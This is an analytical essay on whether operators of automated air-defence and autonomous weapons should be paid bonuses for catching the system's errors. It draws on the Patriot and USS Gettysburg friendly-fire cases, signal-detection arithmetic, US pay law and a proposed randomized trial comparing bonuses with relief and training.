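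The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, improving the links between air-defence units and giving operators more control. The Army increased oversight of firing decisions, added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong.

The Army did not substantially lengthen training. In 2006, it tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults from the war. Simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, who helped evaluate the test. The crews had again completed their training events without reaching the required standard. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had warned about such problems since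 1992 and has an interest in being proved right, but the repeated test failures support him.

### The same causes on a cruiser in 2024

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected safely. The ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel group then attacking the fleet. The Navy published its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

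Many of the problems aboard USS Gettysburg when it shot down a Navy F/A-18 were similar to those Patriot crews faced in 2003. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF kept failing and its data link was degraded. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, so they had trained together too little. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system, and found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

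But investigators also found that the crew could have done more. Key people did not follow procedures, and others ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Navy cited a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, according to Janes, meaning colleagues did too little to challenge or correct one another. Investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire despite the faulty equipment, and the Navy replaced him a little over a month after the incident.

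The Gettysburg is therefore a better case for incentives than either Patriot incident, though mainly for incentives to report faults. Sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, but nobody properly reported this up the chain of command, and the people on watch that night did not know it was down. A detection bonus would have paid them for doubting the identification, but they had not been told that the equipment behind it had failed.

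Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on designers. It argues that opaque systems and systems that fail in unfamiliar situations are "not operator problems", and that the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed once a weapon enters service. The group wants the Pentagon to certify such weapons before awarding contracts. Its argument applies well to the Tornado shootdown, but the Gettysburg's crew also made mistakes that certification would not have prevented.

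On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es, and US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot had misidentified and shot down all three. If so, the incident was an ordinary human misidentification and did not involve a supervised machine.

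The shortage of experienced Patriot crews may get worse before it improves. In 2025 the Army called its Patriot units its "most stressed force element" and planned four new battalions to relieve them (Trevithick, 2025, *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*). Those battalions will need many new operators, and the Army will have to find experienced people to train them.

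## A bonus scheme for operators of autonomous weapons, worked through

The crews who shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq and the Red Sea were not offered bonuses for questioning their automated systems. Ukraine's drone units earn points for hitting the enemy. It is unclear whether any armed force pays operators for catching an automated system's errors, so any such scheme has to start from assumed figures.

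### What the rules allow

US law already gives the armed services several ways to pay people more than their rank earns. Section 352 of Title 37 of the US Code covers extra pay for designated assignments and duties. Section 353 covers bonuses for people who stay certified as proficient in a critical skill, and the services base linguists' bonuses on their language test scores. Britain's Recruitment and Retention Payments go to submariners, aircrew and others whose skills the forces struggle to keep.

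These payments reward people for taking a job, staying in it or proving that they can do it. An operator might earn $300 a month for standing watch and another $200 for passing a yearly test, regardless of what happened in any engagement. A detection bonus would pay for results on a particular shift. Neither section clearly provides for that, so a service that wanted to try it might need Congress to change the law. Section 1124 of Title 10 allows cash awards to service members whose disclosures or suggestions improve operations. Such an award could cover a report that the software misreads a certain kind of track.

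The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, applies to systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*). The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 (Emmons, 2023, *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 edition may no longer be in force. In Congress, a House committee's defence bill also calls for an update, and a Senate draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says the new provisions'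 prospects are uncertain.

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but this need not mean manual control (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Someone must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. An armed force could therefore comply without having anyone check each target, so a bonus for checking targets makes sense only if the force has chosen to keep people in that role.

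The operator's job may also change. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI starting an action while a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If a weapon fires unless someone objects, an operator who stops paying attention in effect approves every shot.

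The services will soon have to decide how much to pay for such work. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026 set 4 December as the date for directing the services on career fields for robotics. The new command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. It would be easier to include pay for proven skill in a new career field from the start than to add it later.

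### One shift in figures

Suppose an operator reviews 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, about one a minute. An outside team has planted errors in ten of them, and the system gets one in 1,000 of the rest wrong. The operator reports 80% of the errors and 5% of the correct recommendations.

| Type of recommendation | Number per shift | Number the operator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 10 | 8 |
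| Real error | about 0.5 | about 0.4 |
| Correct recommendation | about 489.5 | about 24 |

These numbers are illustrative, but in any such job false alarms will far outnumber real catches. Here the operator raises about 62 false alarms on unplanted items for each real error caught, and the colleagues who follow them up may come to expect to find nothing wrong.

Seeing wrong recommendations more often could improve attention by itself. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 volunteers at a US Air Force laboratory watch a scrolling display for 40 minutes and look for matching internet addresses. The volunteers caught 72% of the matches when 5% of updates contained one, and 83% when 20% did. Nearly all the benefit came when the display changed 16 times a minute. At eight changes a minute, they caught about 89% either way. This is weak evidence, with only six people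 in each group, but an operator who sees one recommendation a minute may become little more alert because of the planted errors.

The employer also needs to know who is good at the job. To tell apart two operators who catch shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, the standard formula gives the number of errors each must face:

number = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of declaring one that does not exist. Distinguishing operators who catch 80% and 70% of errors takes about 290 planted errors each, or 29 shifts. Without planted errors, it would take nearly 600 shifts, or more than two and a half years' work at 220 shifts a year.

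A monthly prize for the best score would therefore depend mostly on luck. An operator faces 150 planted errors in 15 shifts, so the difference between two equally good operators' scores has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points from chance alone.

False alarms are far easier to measure than misses, provided someone can establish afterwards which recommendations were correct. Telling a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% rate takes about 430 correct recommendations, which an operator sees in less than one shift. A commander will therefore know within a day who interrupts too often, but may need a month or more to learn who misses too much. Even without a bonus, this puts pressure on operators to approve recommendations.

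### How a charge for false alarms changes behaviour

Suppose the operator earns $10 for each error caught, planted or real, and pays a charge for each false alarm. There are 46.7 correct recommendations for every wrong one. An operator who cares only about the money should therefore report an error when the evidence is at least

46.7 × charge / $10

times as likely under an error as under a correct recommendation. An 80% hit rate with 5% false alarms implies a d′ of about 2.5. The table holds that sensitivity constant and changes only the charge.

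| Charge per false alarm | Planted errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms per shift | Real errors caught in 100 shifts, out of 49 | Average bonus per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 490 | 49 | $105 |
| $0.10 | 9.4 | 85 | 46 | $90 |
| $0.58 | 8.0 | 24 | 39 | $70 |
| $2 | 6.3 | 8 | 31 | $51 |
| $10 | 3.8 | 1 | 19 | $27 |

If an operator earns $10 for each error caught, a charge of 58 cents per false alarm would keep them catching 80% of errors. A manager might think it fair to charge $10, the same as a catch earns, but the operator would then let most errors through, because chances to raise a false alarm are so much more common than chances to catch an error.

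The operator looks equally closely in every row, so an officer might get the same results by giving clearer instructions. The bonus is worth its cost only if it also makes the operator look more closely.

### A missed attack and a wrongful strike

So far, all false alarms have counted equally. In air defence, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the incoming missile would have hit.

Suppose that firing at a friendly aircraft would kill its crew of two. One battery guards a barracks, where a missile that gets through would kill about 20 people. Another guards an empty runway, where the commander considers the damage from a missile about as serious as a one in 100 chance of losing a life. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, the best criterion for stopping an engagement is 999 × 20 / 2, or about 10,000, at the barracks and 999 × 0.01 / 2, or about 5, at the runway. An operator paid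 at the same rates at both sites would be too cautious about firing when defending the barracks or too quick to fire when defending the runway.

The employer could set a separate charge for each place and threat. It would then have to publish how much it values the lives of pilots relative to those of soldiers in barracks, and revise those values whenever people moved. The scheme would also imply that an operator could make up for a wrongful strike by stopping enough missiles, which the law of war does not provide for. A wrongful strike may call for an investigation and perhaps a trial, and a bonus deduction is no substitute for either.

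A qualification test can keep operators from trading one kind of error for the other by setting a separate limit for each. For example, operators might have to catch at least 75% of wrongly recommended strikes and stop no more than 8% of valid engagements. Anyone who met both limits would receive the same monthly payment, and extra catches could not make up for stopping too many valid engagements. With 100 planted errors in the test, an operator who catches 80% in the long run would have about a 9% chance of falling below the first limit, and one who catches 70% would have about a 16% chance of meeting it. A free retest would protect good operators from bad luck but let more weak ones through.

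### Planted errors on live consoles and in simulators

Planting errors during a real watch tests operators when they are tired and don't expect a test, but it also takes up their time. If an operator needs a minute to deal with each planted error, ten of them take up about 2% of the shift, and a missile that arrived at a random moment would have about a 2% chance of coming during a test. Patriot crews had between a few seconds and about a minute to decide, so a test could leave them too little time to stop the missile.

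Planting also makes the weapon more complicated, because the software must keep it from firing when the operator approves a planted strike. A fault in that safeguard could launch an interceptor at a harmless aircraft or stop a launch against a real missile. Airports can tolerate the risk of a similar system because the worst result of a brief confusion is usually a second bag search.

A simulator carries none of these risks, but operators know that it is a simulator. As a middle course, the outside team could replay recorded traffic on a console not connected to the launchers. It would use recordings in which it had identified every track, so it could count false alarms as well as hits. To test operators in realistic conditions, the team could call one to the replay console without warning at four in the morning while a colleague took over the live watch.

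Planting errors in 10% of recommendations instead of 2% would save time, because an operator would need to review only 2,900 recommendations, rather than 14,500, to see 290 planted errors. But an operator who has learned to expect one error in ten will report errors on much weaker evidence, and may do badly on the live console, where errors are 100 times rarer.

The bonus should depend only on replayed cases, because nobody may ever learn whether a spared aircraft was hostile. If the employer treats unproven alarms as false, operators lose money for some correct decisions. If it treats them as correct, operators can raise unproven alarms without losing any money.

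### Paying the operator or the crew

A team's performance takes less time to measure than an individual's. A crew of six sees 60 planted errors a shift, so it would reach 290 in five shifts, while one operator would need 29 shifts. But if the six share $10 for each catch, the person who made it receives only $1.67, and a crew member who does little receives the same amount. Team pay suits a console where people work out a doubtful track together, but it also gives the crew a reason to resent a colleague whose honest doubt lowers the team's score.

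Commanders could reward crews with recognition instead. Eaton (1978), in *Performance Motivation in Armor Training*, measured what motivated 108 American tank crewmen and compared it with their gunnery results. The measure was

motivation = chance that effort brings good performance × sum of (chance that good performance brings each reward × value of that reward).

Eaton counted a commanding officer's commendation, for example, as recognition. Tank commanders, drivers and loaders who were more motivated by recognition generally performed better, and those more motivated by tangible rewards performed worse. Gunners who were more motivated by recognition, however, performed worse. Because the gunner aims and fires, that job is the closest to a weapons operator's, so the study is weak support for replacing a bonus with commendations. Eaton's findings are also correlations, and crews who shot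 badly may have had other reasons to care about tangible rewards.

If an operator believes that trying harder will not reveal any more errors, the first term of the formula is close to zero, and so is the product, however large the bonus.

### Collusion, secrecy and pressure from commanders

Operators who share a base will probably share what they know about the tests, as the missile officers at Malmstrom did. Suppose the library holds 300 planted errors. An operator who sees ten new ones a shift would take 30 shifts to see them all, but ten operators who told each other what they had seen could cover the library in three. The outside team can slow this by adding new cases and using each one rarely. It can also use a pass mark instead of a ranking, as the Air Force did after Malmstrom.

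Secrecy creates a less obvious problem, because an enemy can plant errors too. Langhals (2001), in *The Affect of Varying Arousal Methods Upon Vigilance and Error Detection*, considers attackers who alter an opponent's data but leave the system running so that commanders keep trusting it. An operator used to planted test errors might dismiss such an alteration as another test. Keeping the tests off live consoles removes that reason to dismiss it, because anything odd on a live screen must then be a fault, an attack or a real event.

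An enemy could also exploit the charge for false alarms. Sawyer and colleagues note that designers of intrusion-detection software make it flag anything resembling a known attack, and that attackers can disguise their code to increase false positives. Someone who flooded an air-defence screen with suspicious but harmless tracks would make raising alarms more likely to cost operators money just when they most needed to raise them. This is another reason not to charge for false alarms on a live watch.

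Secrecy also makes a scheme hard to audit. The armed forces can't publish how often their operators fail to identify a friendly aircraft, so outsiders can't check the operators' success rate. An inspector general with the necessary clearances could verify the scores, while the service published the payment rules and the number of people who qualified. That would be better than no audit, though the inspector would still work for the government that runs the scheme.

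Commanders can do the most to defeat the scheme. Under the revised targeting doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", NDTV reports. If each of an operator's 24 false alarms in a shift delays an engagement by a minute, the unit loses 24 minutes, and a commander under pressure to act faster will notice. A $10 bonus means little to a captain who fears a poor evaluation for slowing things down. The outside team should therefore give commanders only a list of who has qualified and anonymous results that show what the crew needs to practise. No payment rule can stop commanders from forming their own opinions of people who interrupt them, but banning any mention of good-faith alarms in evaluations might help.

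### Restraint as a duty

The most serious objection to the scheme is moral. The Congressional Research Service notes that US policy requires anyone who decides to use an autonomous weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. A soldier who spares a civilian is obeying that law. Paying the soldier $10 for it suggests that restraint is optional and worth little, and might crowd out the sense of duty that the armed forces depend on. It could also embarrass a government in court, where a lawyer might ask why its soldiers need a bonus to avoid shooting the wrong people.

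Armies already pay professionals for doing their duty, and nobody thinks that an army surgeon's extra pay puts a price on patients' lives, because the surgeon receives it for being qualified. Paying the surgeon $10 for each patient who survived would look very different. The objection that a bonus puts a price on lives therefore succeeds against a bonus for each real strike that an operator stops. It has much less force against a monthly payment for passing a test on recorded cases, because the operator earns the same whatever happens on the live console.

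A defender of the bonus could also argue that results matter more than motives, though nobody has shown that paying for real catches would save aircrews. If it saved ten aircrews and left a few operators with a more mercenary view of their work, most pilots would probably accept that.

### The same money spent on rest, colleagues or training

At a charge of 58 cents, the bonus costs about $70 a shift. If an operator's time costs the employer $50 an hour, the bonus money could instead pay for 84 minutes of relief, enough for eight ten-minute breaks. A break after each half-hour of watching, as at Fort Bliss, would mean 12 breaks in an eight-hour shift and cost $100. The Fort Bliss trainees watched for only 90 minutes, so it is uncertain whether breaks would keep working through a whole shift. These figures also exclude the time needed for handovers.

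A second operator for the full shift would cost $400, nearly six times as much as the bonus. The benefit depends on how the two combine their judgements:

| Who can stop an engagement | Errors caught | False alarms per shift |
|---|---|---|
| One operator working alone | 80% | 24 |
| Either of two operators | 96% | 48 |
| Two operators, only if they agree | 64% | 1 |

These figures assume that the two make their mistakes independently, which they won't if both see the same false track.

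The employer could instead divide the recommendations between two consoles. In the Air Force experiment, people caught 89% of the signals when the display changed eight times a minute and 66% when it changed 16 times. Halving the pace might help as much during a large raid, but it may help little when recommendations arrive only once a minute.

Training is the only one of these options meant to make errors easier to recognise. At 220 shifts a year, the bonus costs $15,400 per operator. If an instructor's time, like the operator's, costs $50 an hour, that would pay for 154 hours of individual teaching, or nearly four working weeks, before the cost of the simulator. If the teaching raised d′ from 2.5 to 3, the operator would catch 91% of errors with the same 24 false alarms a shift. Without the extra skill, catching 91% would mean raising about 63 false alarms a shift. Nobody knows whether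 154 hours would improve d′ that much.

Changes to the work itself might cost less. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) treat motivation as a condition for effective oversight and look for ways to support it through the design of the work. They gave 12 computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, work that made a real contribution, and contact with other people doing the same job. An air defence operator who has to approve 500 recommendations a shift may feel much the same, although the work is very different from marking student tests.

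Langhals proposed a cheaper remedy, using visual and audible cues to remind people that the data may be wrong. In a simulated command-and-control task, the type of cue affected people's alertness more than their age did. The evidence that greater alertness improved vigilance was only moderate. People also stop noticing familiar cues, so designers would have to keep varying them.

### A trial that could settle the matter

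The figures above cannot show whether a bonus would beat these alternatives, but an experiment could. An armed force could take 40 crews of six operators, about as many crews as the Army had Patriot batteries in the 2003 war, and assign them at random to four groups of ten. Assigning whole crews would keep people on the same watch from comparing different pay. Each group would receive something worth $70 per operator per shift:

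- flat watch pay, whatever the operator's results;
- a bonus for errors caught on the replay console, less a charge for false alarms;
- 84 minutes of extra relief in each shift;
- extra training.

All crews would spend about one shift a month on the replay console and receive the same feedback afterwards, so neither the planted errors nor the feedback could explain a difference between groups. Since only one shift in 18 would be on the replay console, the bonus would have to rise to $180 for a catch and about $10.50 for a false alarm to average $70 over all shifts. The flat-pay group would receive as much money as the bonus group, so if both improved equally, the money would have helped, but tying it to results would have added nothing.

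The main test should be how well crews do on live watch, where they earn nothing extra for a catch. Over a year, the 60 operators in each group would work 13,200 shifts and face about 6,500 real errors. An outside team could examine a random tenth of the recordings, using flight records to establish which aircraft were friendly. It would find roughly 650 errors per group, enough to tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 86% if all the crews were alike. Crews will differ, so the team should also measure each one for several months before the pay changes and compare its results before and after. The team would have to leave out tracks it could not identify and report how many there were.

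The team could use the same recordings to check whether the bonus made people less candid. At an 80% catch rate, the team would find about 130 missed errors per group and could check how many the operators had already reported. That is roughly enough misses to distinguish a group that reports 60% of them from one that reports 40%. The team should also record performance by hour of the shift to see whether any benefit lasts.

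Before the trial, the researchers should list which results would count as success and give the list to someone outside the chain of command. They should stop the bonus at once if crews that receive it begin to block many more valid engagements. After a year, they should withdraw the bonus and keep measuring for three months, because at Fort Bliss the paid men appeared to do worse once their pay ended.

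The bonus would be worth adopting if crews who received it caught more real errors than crews given relief or training, without raising more false alarms or reporting fewer of their own mistakes. Improvement on the replay console alone would not justify the bonus, because the errors there are planted.
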